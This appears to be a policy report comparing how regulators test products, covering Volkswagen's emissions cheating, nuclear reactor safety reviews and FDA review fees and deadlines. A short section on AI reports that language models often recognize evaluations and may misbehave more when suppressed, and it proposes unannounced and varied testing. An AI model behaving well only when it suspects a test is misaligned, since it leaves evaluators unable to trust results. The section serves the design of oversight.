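Before Volkswagen's cheating was discovered, the EPA had both the equipment to test diesel cars on the road and a reason to do so. It had brought cases over hidden devices in cars since 1973, including one against Volkswagen itself in 1974. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled charges that their software saved fuel on the highway but increased pollution. The EPA began a program of on-road truck tests in 2005, and in 2007 it measured 54 truck models with portable equipment. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but analysts noticed this only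 when they later reexamined the data.

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA warned all manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably encounter. In its "special testing", the agency varies the standard cycles, adds new ones and tests cars on the road. It doesn't tell manufacturers which methods it will use. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed devices in about 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

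The 2018 audit concluded that the new controls gave reasonable assurance of catching fraud. The best evidence was that they had caught other companies, although those cases can't show how many devices the controls missed. The auditors also found that the EPA had no written procedures for special testing, and that its compliance staff had not grown since 2012 although applications had increased. They warned that without written procedures, the agency might drop the tests when money was short.

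### European type approval

In Europe, an authority must approve a new vehicle model for safety and pollution before it can be sold. Each member state has an approval authority, and one country's approval is valid throughout the European Union. The authority appoints test houses, known as technical services, to run the tests or watch the manufacturer run them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the test house, and can also choose which country to apply in.

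This arrangement spreads the cost and gives small countries access to specialists. It also means that a strict test house risks losing customers to a more lenient one, and a strict authority can lose applications to another country. Under the old rules, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, even if another government found a problem. The manufacturer also supplied the car for testing, and could choose one that performed better than the average production car.

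Officials knew before the scandal that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's research center had measured the gap by 2011, and a working group was already designing an on-road test for type approval when ICCT (2014) published measurements from 15 diesel cars over 6,400 kilometers. Europe also banned defeat devices, but an exception for protecting the engine left manufacturers room to reduce pollution controls in conditions such as cool weather. Across 11 large markets, diesel cars that had passed laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real driving (ICCT (2017)). Much of the excess came from manufacturers optimizing cars for an undemanding test, which was often legal.

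The scandal sped up the reforms. New models had to pass a test on public roads from September 2017, and all new cars had to from September 2019. As a concession to manufacturers, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and it later tightened this allowance.

Another law, in force since September 2020, requires each EU country to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. The Commission had proposed to end direct payments from manufacturers to test houses, but under the final law manufacturers still pay for the first test, and the law relies mainly on audits of the test houses and on these later checks.

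The table compares how well each kind of test deals with two tricks, a car the manufacturer has specially prepared and software that recognizes the test.

| Test | Who supplies the car | How the tester drives or loads it | Exposes a specially prepared car? | Exposes software that recognizes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NHTSA compliance test** | Dealers | Published procedure | Yes | Unlikely |
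| **EPA retest before approval** | Manufacturer | Standard cycles | No | No |
| **EPA test of cars in use** | Private owners | Standard cycles | Yes | No |
| **EPA special testing** | Manufacturer or private owners | Varied cycles and road driving | Only if the car comes from an owner | Often |
| **European type approval before 2017** | Manufacturer | Standard cycle | No | No |
| **European market checks since 2020** | The authority's own choice | Laboratory and road tests | Yes | Often |

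### AI models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognize tests, but an AI model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it, because its training material includes descriptions of tests and because test scenarios often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

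Developers have since reported models that write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In early 2026 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of a new Anthropic model partly for this reason. It had found no serious misconduct, but the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would behave outside one. A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily behave differently, but some experiments have found that models misbehave more often when researchers suppress the internal signals linked to suspecting a test. Counting written remarks also misses models that recognize a test without mentioning it.

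A government tester could test a model unannounced by using the public version through ordinary accounts, much as NHTSA buys vehicles from dealers, and check that it matches the version the developer submitted. This would catch a developer that had submitted a specially prepared model, but it would not alone prevent a model from recognizing artificial questions. The Commerce Department's center can already test Chinese models whose weights anyone may download, without asking their makers. For closed models, a developer could still spot unusual accounts, and its terms of service may forbid some tests.

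For that, testers need something closer to the drive through California. They could build tests from real tasks, vary the details each time, and compare a model's behavior in tests with samples of its behavior in actual use. Developers hold the records of actual use, and customers' privacy limits who may read them. Those records also exist only once people have started using the model, and no responsible tester would look for the most dangerous abilities by letting a model use them on real targets. Tests before deployment therefore remain necessary, and a large gap between behavior in those tests and in later use would give a regulator reason to start varying the test, as it gave CARB.

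## Using national laboratories and technical support organizations: nuclear regulators

California's regulators could keep changing how they drove a Volkswagen until the company could no longer explain the results. Nuclear regulators can't test a reactor this way, because the accident they worry about most would wreck the plant. They depend on small experiments and on computer models, called codes, that engineers check against those experiments. Few regulators have enough specialists and equipment to do this alone, so most turn to national laboratories or to a technical support organization (TSO), a standing expert body that does analysis and research for the regulator.

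### Checking an accident nobody can stage

In the accident that dominates these calculations, a large coolant pipe breaks and most of the water escapes as steam within seconds, a stage called blowdown. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so emergency systems have to refill the reactor before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, gets too hot. American rules limit the cladding to 2,200°F.

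The vendor uses its own code to calculate the peak temperature. NRC staff then ask which experiments the code can reproduce. Some experiments isolate one process, such as water rising through a bundle of electrically heated rods, and others copy a whole plant at small scale. No small copy keeps every proportion of the full plant. A narrow pipe has more metal wall per gallon of water than a wide one, so the hot metal heats the water more. A code can therefore match every small experiment and still be wrong about a large plant.

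For important designs, the staff or a contractor also do a confirmatory analysis, in which they build their own model of the plant in a different code and simulate the same accident. The two results don't have to agree exactly, but a large gap gives the reviewers something specific to ask the vendor about. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC wrote that twenty years of experience had shown independent analysis with independent methods to be "the most effective way" to review a company's methods. The agency sometimes also pays for experiments. In the 1990s it ran its own scaled tests of Westinghouse's AP600, a design that uses gravity instead of pumps to cool the core, at facilities in Japan and Oregon.

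Two codes can still share a mistake if their authors learned from the same experiments. That happened with the best-known test of emergency cooling.

### The LOFT reactor

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a working reactor that engineers built to break its cooling system. They first expected to run the test in the winter of 1968, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. In the meantime, regulators had to judge new license applications without the results. The first test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978, five years after the AEC had issued its final rule on emergency cooling.

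*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes the design of LOFT, which produced 50 megawatts of heat. Its designers scaled the volumes of its parts to its power. One working loop of pipes represented three of the four loops in a large plant, and a second loop, with valves that opened in a fraction of a second, imitated the broken one. The fuel had the same properties as commercial fuel, but the core was only about half as long as a commercial one. The team raised the power in steps because the computer codes of the time were too simple to predict how severe a test would be.

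In the first nuclear test, L2-2, the reactor ran at about half power before valves opened to simulate a complete pipe break. The codes had predicted that the fuel would peak at 1,350°F and that cooling would take 90 seconds to return. The fuel peaked at 960°F, and cooling returned in 44 seconds. Time reported that an NRC official declared the $10 million exercise a success.

Henry Kendall, who had challenged the AEC at the core-cooling hearings, called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2% of a typical plant's output. His colleague Robert Pollard compared it to "using a kite to prove a moon rocket will work". A LOFT scientist replied that nobody has to crash 747s into buildings to test their safety.

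The result was also less of a success for the emergency system than it first appeared. Linebarger, in *Summary of LOCE L2-2/L2-3 Analysis and LOFT/Zion Prototypic Study*, showed that the fuel reached its peak temperature and began to cool before any emergency water arrived. The pumps in the intact loop were still running, and about two and a half seconds after the break, hot fluid reached the broken pipe and sharply reduced the flow out of it. For the next two seconds, more water entered the reactor vessel than left it, and this surge cooled the core. The emergency system later refilled the vessel and finished the cooling. A second test, L2-3, run at the fuel power of a normal commercial plant, followed the same pattern, and the fuel temperature peaked at about 1,185°F.

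Neither of the main codes had predicted the early cooling. Engineers first had to rule out a measurement fault, because LOFT's thermometers sat on the outside of the fuel rods and might have drawn heat away like fins. Tests in other facilities showed that the thermometers lowered the readings somewhat but that the cooling was real. R. A. Nelson, whose analysis accompanied Linebarger's, traced the error to how the codes calculated heat transfer from the rods to the water. One code reproduced the result after he changed a single formula. However, matching a test after the fact is little evidence that a code will predict the next one, and Modro and colleagues reported in 1989 that newer codes still got the fuel temperatures during blowdown wrong, although they calculated the water flow fairly well.

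LOFT's operators then tried to prevent the early cooling in a 1982 test, L2-5, by shutting off the pumps immediately and disconnecting the flywheels that normally keep them turning. The fuel reached about 1,480°F, roughly 700 degrees below the limit. Modro and colleagues concluded that only this unlikely combination would prevent the early cooling, and that the same was probably true of commercial reactors.

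Linebarger had gone further in answering Kendall's objection about size. He compared LOFT measurements with calculations for Zion, a commercial plant in Illinois, and found that Zion should get about 3.7 times as much water for each unit of volume in the lower part of the vessel. On this analysis, LOFT's fuel should get hotter than Zion's. The Zion calculations came from a version of a code that had missed the early cooling in LOFT, but Linebarger argued that the code had predicted the flow of water well, which was what the comparison needed. He also wrote that the LOFT tests did not demonstrate the safety of a full-scale plant.

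On one point, LOFT's results were more reassuring than those of the tests that had started the controversy. About a third of LOFT's emergency water ran out through the break, compared with about 90% in the nine-inch model core used in those tests.

LOFT's operators ran 44 experiments in nine years, and a group of ten countries paid for the later ones. In the last experiment, in July 1985, they deliberately melted a bundle of fuel. Having test equipment and staff already in place also helped in an emergency. After the Three Mile Island accident, Idaho engineers took less than a day to alter the piping of Semiscale, a smaller test rig, to match the damaged plant. Their results helped calm fears that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would explode.

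### The 1988 rule

The 1973 rule required companies to make pessimistic assumptions at many steps of the calculation. They could not count on the fuel cooling early, even if their codes predicted it. In September 1988 the NRC allowed companies, as an alternative, to calculate what would realistically happen, as long as they also estimated the uncertainty in the result. The limit of 2,200°F stayed the same.

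The NRC argued that LOFT and other research had shown the old method to be far too pessimistic. It also thought that unrealistic calculations could lead to worse designs and operating procedures, and that they raised the cost of electricity by holding some reactors below the power they could safely produce. The agency relaxed its error-reporting requirements as well, so that companies would report and recalculate less often. They could report small errors once a year, but had 30 days to report mistakes or code changes whose effects on the calculated temperature added up to more than 50°F. Errors in opposite directions did not cancel out, because a code with two large mistakes is unreliable even if they happen to balance.

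NRC commissioner James Asselstine had asked whether reactors should be barred from raising their power until the agency resolved its open safety questions. More power means more radioactive material in the core. The staff answered that a 5% increase would change the risk negligibly compared with the uncertainty about how much material would escape in a meltdown. Nineteen commenters from the industry supported the rule. An anonymous commenter opposed it and claimed that insiders would be afraid to comment, but the NRC dismissed this claim because the commenter gave no specifics. Asselstine had also asked for a review by an outside group such as the American Physical Society. The NRC declined, though its advisory committee and another panel had examined the new method of estimating uncertainty. Both were generally favorable, but some reviewers doubted that the NRC could show the method worked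 for every stage of the accident.

The research supports the NRC's claim about large pipe breaks. But the agency thought the choice of method made little difference to public safety, because such breaks were so improbable. Small breaks are more likely, and a leak can also come from a valve. At Three Mile Island, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a relief valve opened when the pressure rose and then failed to close. The new method also spread slowly. Most plants still relied on the old method when the NRC amended it in 2000.

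### The NRC's research office

The 1974 act that created the NRC also established its research office. The commission appoints the office's director, who recommends the research needed for licensing and either carries it out or pays others to do it. According to FindLaw's copy of the act, other federal agencies must supply research that the NRC requests, at the NRC's expense. The U.S. Code describes the purpose of the research as "confirmatory assessment", so Congress expected the NRC to check the industry's work, not develop reactors.

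Congress gave the NRC a research budget but left the laboratories with the agency that promoted nuclear power. Idaho, Oak Ridge, Sandia and others now belong to the Department of Energy, and contractors run most of them. Callan (1998), then the NRC's top staff official, told the commissioners in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* that these laboratories had done most of the agency's research for more than 20 years. Callan added that some of their skills and equipment might not exist anywhere else in the country. A new set of hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

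### Laboratories with more than one customer

The arrangement worked with few conflicts while the NRC regulated private companies and the Energy Department stayed outside its authority. Avoiding conflicts became harder when the department itself needed NRC licenses, for example to store the melted fuel from Three Mile Island in Idaho. Congress had also told the laboratories to pass their technology on to private companies, which gave them commercial work that competed with the NRC's.

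A 1978 law requires anyone seeking an NRC research contract to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The NRC can accept a contractor with a conflict only if conditions in the contract remove the conflict, or if using that contractor is in the national interest and the conditions at least reduce it. Callan explained that in practice a laboratory could not review an application from the Energy Department, and needed a waiver to help the NRC interpret rules that applied to the department. It could still train inspectors, do research on commercial reactors, and collect but not analyze data.

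The NRC's most thorough solution dates from the 1980s, when the Energy Department was preparing to apply for a license to bury nuclear waste. The department controlled the best laboratories and had hired most of the qualified private firms. The NRC therefore set up its own research center at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas and decided which other customers the center could take. When the Idaho storage application arrived, the NRC could send the review to the center.

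Callan considered a larger center the best way to avoid conflicts, but he noted that it could take years to develop expertise and that the NRC would have to keep paying specialists it needed only occasionally. More waivers would be quick and cheap, but frequent use would weaken the policy's credibility. The NRC (1999) later counted 28 technical areas in which wider regulation of the Energy Department could create conflicts for the department's laboratories.

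Since 2005, Congress has allowed the NRC to hire the Energy Department or its laboratories even when nothing can reduce a conflict of interest, provided the NRC finds "adequate justification", according to the U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017). Private contractors have no such exception. The exception keeps unique equipment available to the NRC, but it also means that the Energy Department, which has the greatest interest in new reactors, faces the weakest rule.

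### France, Germany and Japan

Other countries have put their experts in different places, and two have recently moved them.

| | Expert body | Who owns and pays for it | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | IRSN, created in 2002, with about 1,700 staff | The state, with a contribution from nuclear operators | Merged with the regulator in January 2025 |
| **Germany** | GRS, a nonprofit company founded in 1977 | Owned by the federal government, technical inspection companies and two states; paid mainly through federal contracts | Still separate |
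| **Japan** | JNES, created in 2003, with about 400 staff | The state | Absorbed by the regulator in March 2014 |

In France, IRSN (the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety) assessed each technical question and the regulator, ASN, made the decision. IRSN published its advice, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from it. In February 2023 the government, which was preparing to build six large reactors and extend the lives of old ones, proposed merging IRSN and ASN. It argued that a single body would work faster and concentrate scarce expertise. IRSN's staff went on strike, and the National Assembly voted the plan down that March. Opponents said the separation had helped win public trust, and that a reorganization would slow reviews and drive experts to better-paid jobs in industry just as the work increased.

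Parliament passed a revised plan in 2024, and the new authority, ASNR, opened on January 1, 2025. The law requires it to separate the people who assess a case from those who prepare the decision. This preserves some of the old arrangement, but both groups now answer to the same leaders, who can settle disagreements before outsiders learn of them. It is too early to tell whether reviews have become faster or weaker.

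Japan merged the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) into its nuclear regulator for nearly the opposite reason. France had a strong regulator and wanted speed, whereas Japan's new regulator opened in 2012 with too few people who understood reactors. The parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima had found that the old regulator lacked the knowledge to challenge the power companies. JNES had the engineers, but being separate had not made it independent. In 2011 Japanese newspapers reported that it had copied some inspection procedures from documents drafted by the companies it was inspecting. The merger brought its engineers into the agency that made the decisions, but they joined a civil service that often moves people between posts. In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency still urged the regulator to attract more experienced staff and improve their skills.

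Germany had no single regulator for GRS to join, because the states license and supervise reactors under federal oversight. As a separate company, GRS can serve several ministries and foreign regulators, which has helped it keep its experts since Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023. GRS took part in the LOFT research and checked its own computer code against the results. But because it depends on contracts, it studies mostly what ministries will pay for. Some of its owners also inspect plants for the states, so GRS can end up judging its owners' work.

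A separate technical body is most useful when it can publish views that the regulator dislikes. If the body can't do that, the regulator probably gains more from having the engineers present when it makes decisions.

### The NRC's plan to "right-size" research

The NRC is keeping its research office but intends to rely more on other agencies' work. In February it announced its largest reorganization since 1987, saying the changes would support national goals for faster licensing (NRC (2026)). The NRC promises a "right-sized" research program that uses related work by the Energy Department's laboratories, according to its *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page, updated in April. The office will serve the whole agency and take over technical training. The NRC cannot abolish the office without a new law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's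 Strategic Direction*, but current law leaves the commission wide freedom to decide what research it does.

There is a reasonable case for sharing. The Energy Department owns most of the equipment, and paying for the same experiment twice would waste money that the NRC could spend on reviews. Companies, laboratories and foreign regulators checked their codes against LOFT, and the department's ownership of the reactor did not make the test less useful to the NRC.

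Sharing becomes risky when the NRC relies on the department's conclusions as well as its measurements. The department now authorizes test reactors itself and wants the NRC to license the same designs quickly. Its laboratories also help some companies develop these reactors. If the NRC cuts back its own codes and the staff who run them, it will be less able to notice a mistake in the department's analysis. It would be sensible to follow Callan's distinction between collecting data and analyzing them, with the NRC sharing the collection but doing its own analysis. The NRC could also publish which confirmatory analyses it still does for each new design.

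### Outside evaluators of AI models

Government testers of AI models also depend on outside experts, some of whom work for the developers. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 for knowledge that could help someone build a bomb. The department's laboratories also use developers' models in their research. In 2025 the European Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing the risks of AI models.

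Developers choose their own outside evaluators, which are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Irregular, a security company, works for developers under commercial contracts. An evaluator that charges developers can grow with demand but risks losing customers if its findings are harsh. A donor-funded evaluator avoids that pressure but still needs the developer's permission to access the model.

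*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, in which private auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their conclusions would lapse when the underlying facts changed. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more access and let them rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

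To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain business from such a system, which is a reason to set up the oversight body early. Private auditors could hire specialists faster than most governments can, but a developer could still decline an audit unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required one.

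## Fees, review deadlines and safety after approval

Regulators that use other organizations' laboratories still need money for their own reviewers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid a growing share of the FDA's review costs, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines for its decisions. Researchers have debated since 2008 whether those deadlines lead the agency to approve unsafe drugs.

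### The 1992 bargain

The 1962 law gave FDA reviewers much more to check, and Congress did not pay for enough people to check it. In *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025), Andrew Kish, an official in the FDA's drug center, recalled backlogs of overdue applications and too few staff to clear them. Companies were losing sales while their patents ran, and patient groups, especially those for people with AIDS, wanted new drugs sooner.

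Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, drug companies pay fees, the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and the agency commits to goals for how quickly it will decide on applications. The fees lapse after five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the next goals with the industry's trade associations and writes them into a "commitment letter" for Congress.

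In fiscal 2025, a company paid $4.3 million to file an application with clinical data, plus an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product. Fees covered 7% of the review program's cost in 1993 and 78% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the program's annual cost grew from $135 million to $1.7 billion.

A company owes the application fee when it files, whatever the FDA later decides, and the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug reviews above a set minimum. The agency is under pressure because Congress must renew the fee law every five years. Without a renewal, the FDA would lose most of the money that pays its drug reviewers, so it needs the industry's support in Congress each time.

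The FDA promises to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months, and it aims for six months on "priority" drugs, those that would be a significant advance on existing treatment. Either an approval or a refusal meets the goal if it is on time. Since 2012, the clock for drugs with a new active ingredient has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so decisions on them are due about 12 months after submission, or eight for priority drugs.

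Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Because the deadlines and the extra reviewers were introduced together, these averages can't show which made more difference. A new testing body would want to know which did, since it could charge fees without promising dates.

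### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who had co-written the study of the 1938 drug act, published a paper on the deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. The paper covered every new active ingredient the FDA had approved since 1950, and found that once the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before them. Among drugs submitted since January 1993, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline as for all the others. The estimate was very rough because withdrawals are rare, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to 27.8 times. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that approving many drugs "right up against the deadline" might have unintended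 consequences for safety.

FDA economists replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. He said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. His original figures had been 14% and 3%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected percentages work out to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 or 12 in the second. Reclassifying a few drugs can therefore change the result a good deal, which is why the two sides argued over individual warnings.

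*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period than Carpenter's earlier study with other co-authors. It used a matching method to compare similar drugs, and again found higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings, safety alerts and major label changes among those approved just before the deadline. Data from the FDA's expert panels suggested that haste might do damage late in the review, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

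Carpenter and colleagues' account of the FDA's incentives is persuasive. A missed deadline is visible the next day, and the agency may lose money or staff over it, whereas a bad approval may take years to show and may never be traced back to the review. The paper links the later safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths, but it acknowledges that deadlines may do more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

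In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the analysis on data they had cleaned and added variables that they thought the 2012 paper had wrongly omitted. They found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was then "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so by then both sides were defending positions they had already published.

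*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 71 of them had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Drugs approved near a review deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as other drugs, after adjustment for the type of drug and other factors. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many as drugs with longer reviews.

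That last result suggests that haste alone isn't to blame, because if it were, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most safety problems. More likely, reviewers finish easy cases early, while drugs with ambiguous safety data take until the deadline and would have had more problems under any timetable. None of these studies randomly assigned drugs to long or short reviews, and statistical adjustment can't fully account for how worrying a drug's data looked to reviewers.

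Still, the bunching is hard to explain without the deadlines, since approvals had not clustered at those points before 1993. The link also appeared in Downing's sample, half of which came from years that the 2008 study did not cover. Drugs approved near a deadline probably do differ from the rest. It is still unknown how much of that difference the deadlines cause, and how much arises because the hard cases are left to the last few weeks.

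### What faster reviews were worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the health benefits and harms of the fee program. They estimated how much earlier the program had brought drugs to market, valued the earlier sales, and converted that value into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. To estimate the harms, they attributed to the program all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on that assumption, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life.

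Both numbers depend heavily on the method. Spending by patients and insurers only roughly measures a drug's health benefit, and the harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning. Philipson and colleagues also assessed the whole program, including the extra reviewers, so their result can't show that the deadlines were worthwhile. The program's net benefit could be large even if decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline are often poor. Given this possibility, Carpenter's 2008 paper recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times reported.

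### Vioxx and the powers of 2007

Large trials miss some harms however long the review takes, and when Merck's painkiller Vioxx was on sale, the FDA had little power over drugs it had already approved. The agency approved Vioxx in May 1999. In 2000 Merck published a trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA could ask for a new warning but not order one, and its main alternative was to start proceedings to take the drug off the market. The FDA and Merck discussed the warning's wording until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his co-authors later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of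 serious heart disease in the United States.

The fee program had contributed to the weakness. For the program's first ten years, the law did not let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the new money went only to reviews.

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. If the FDA learns of a possible serious risk, it can now require the company to study the risk after approval. It can also order a label change. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain its objection, and if talks fail, the FDA can impose the change. For some drugs, the FDA can demand a risk management plan that limits who may prescribe or take them, which is how it restricted rosiglitazone. Companies that disobey face fines of up to $250,000 per violation, rising to $10 million if the violation continues.

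The act also required the FDA to build a monitoring system, now called Sentinel, that searches insurance claims and medical records for signs of harm. Before that, the agency relied mainly on reports from doctors, patients and companies. Such reports can reveal an unusual new side effect, but they are poor at detecting a rise in common problems like heart attacks, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

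Doernberg and colleagues studied 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 to test whether the FDA acted faster under its new powers. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* summarizes the results. The FDA or the manufacturer took at least one safety action on 23% of the drugs, but only 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimated time to the first action was 40% of what it had been before the act, but the plausible range, from 15% to 107%, included no change. Among the 91 drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

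By its own account, the study was not designed to show cause. The FDA has approved more drugs on limited evidence since 2007, and warnings for such drugs tend to come early regardless of the agency's powers. Drugs whose reviews lasted more than 400 days also had earlier safety actions, which again suggests that slow reviews tend to involve difficult drugs. The most direct evidence that the new powers sped up safety actions is that these actions came sooner when the FDA had required studies at approval.

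The FDA has used its penalties sparingly. RAPS reported that a search of the agency's warning letters from 2012 onward found only one about required studies. It went to Merck, which had missed dates in a study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. An FDA spokesperson said the agency prefers to give firms a chance to correct the problem before fining them. According to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, FDA staff wrote that 88% of required studies were on schedule in fiscal 2015. The site also said the agency had admitted it had never fined a company for failing to do one. If the 88% figure is right, the threat of penalties may have been enough to keep most studies on schedule. But a study that is on schedule can still be years from a result, and patients take the drug in the meantime.

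### The proposal for 2028 to 2032

The current fee law expires in September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published the terms it had negotiated with the industry for the next five years. Congress still has to enact them. According to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026), the review-time goals stay the same.

The most interesting change concerns factories. FDA inspectors often visit the plant that will make a new drug, and if they find faults late in the review, the agency may have to refuse the application. Under the proposal, the company could meet FDA staff to discuss its repairs, and the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months. Companies could also ask for a meeting about their factories three to six months before they apply. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) sets out these terms. The extension helps companies because a three-month delay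 is better than a refusal and a second review. It also lets reviewers avoid the dilemma that Carpenter and his co-authors described, though only for manufacturing problems.

Other proposed changes use the fees for purposes unrelated to the cost of reviewing drugs. A company would pay half the application fee if its data came partly from an early trial begun in the United States after October 1, 2027. At 2025 rates, the discount would exceed $2 million. Only companies based in the United States could get the small-business waiver. The FDA sets its fees to raise a fixed total, so discounts for some companies raise fees for the rest. The proposal would also reserve money to bring the program's staff back to about its fiscal 2025 level.

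The bargaining took place mostly between the FDA and the companies. The agency's page *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups over the same weeks. At a later meeting in April, some of these groups objected that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety and that the agreement had no measures of public health, according to a summary in FDA (2026). They also objected that independent researchers were excluded from planned meetings between the FDA and companies about Sentinel. The agency replied that the changes mostly refined existing practice and would not weaken its standards.

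The number of meetings does not prove that the companies got their way, since much of the agenda was technical and the companies will pay the fees. But the groups were right about the missing measures. The proposal includes an outside assessment of first reviews, which would study approvals, refusals, missed dates and communication between the FDA and companies, but it is not due to check what happens to the drugs afterwards. The FDA could add that at little cost because it already holds the dates of every approval and every later warning. Independent researchers could then settle the argument over deadlines with data that neither side had assembled.

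### Who pays at the NRC and the FAA

Fees cover most of the NRC's budget, a larger share than at the FDA. The NRC bills applicants by the hour and charges every licensee an annual fee for work that benefits the industry in general. Hourly billing encourages companies to submit complete applications, because a sloppy one brings more questions and a larger bill. It also makes the cost of getting a first reactor design reviewed hard to predict, which small developers have long complained about.

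President Trump's 2025 order told the NRC to put fixed caps on these charges, and a rule that took effect in August 2026 does so. The NRC expects the caps may bring in new applicants and more requests from existing licensees, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant stops paying, and other licensees or taxpayers must cover the cost of further questions. A cap can therefore press staff to finish, much as a deadline does.

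The FAA charges American manufacturers nothing for certifying an airplane. It pays its staff from the general budget and from a trust fund supported by taxes on airline tickets, air cargo and aviation fuel. The agency therefore doesn't have to negotiate fees with manufacturers every five years, as the FDA does with drug companies. But Congress has not funded enough engineers, so the FAA delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturers' own employees, and manufacturers pay for that work even without a fee. If they paid a fee instead, the person who decides whether an airplane complies would at least work for the government. The European Union's aviation regulator charges manufacturers for certification.

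Fees do not fully protect an agency from lapses in congressional funding. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. American taxpayers currently fund CAISI's testing of AI models, though Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body.

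### What happens when the deadline passes

Congress can press an agency to act faster by setting a nonbinding target, a legal deadline that an affected company can ask a court to enforce, or a penalty for missing a deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. The strongest method is a default rule, which decides the matter automatically if the agency misses its deadline.

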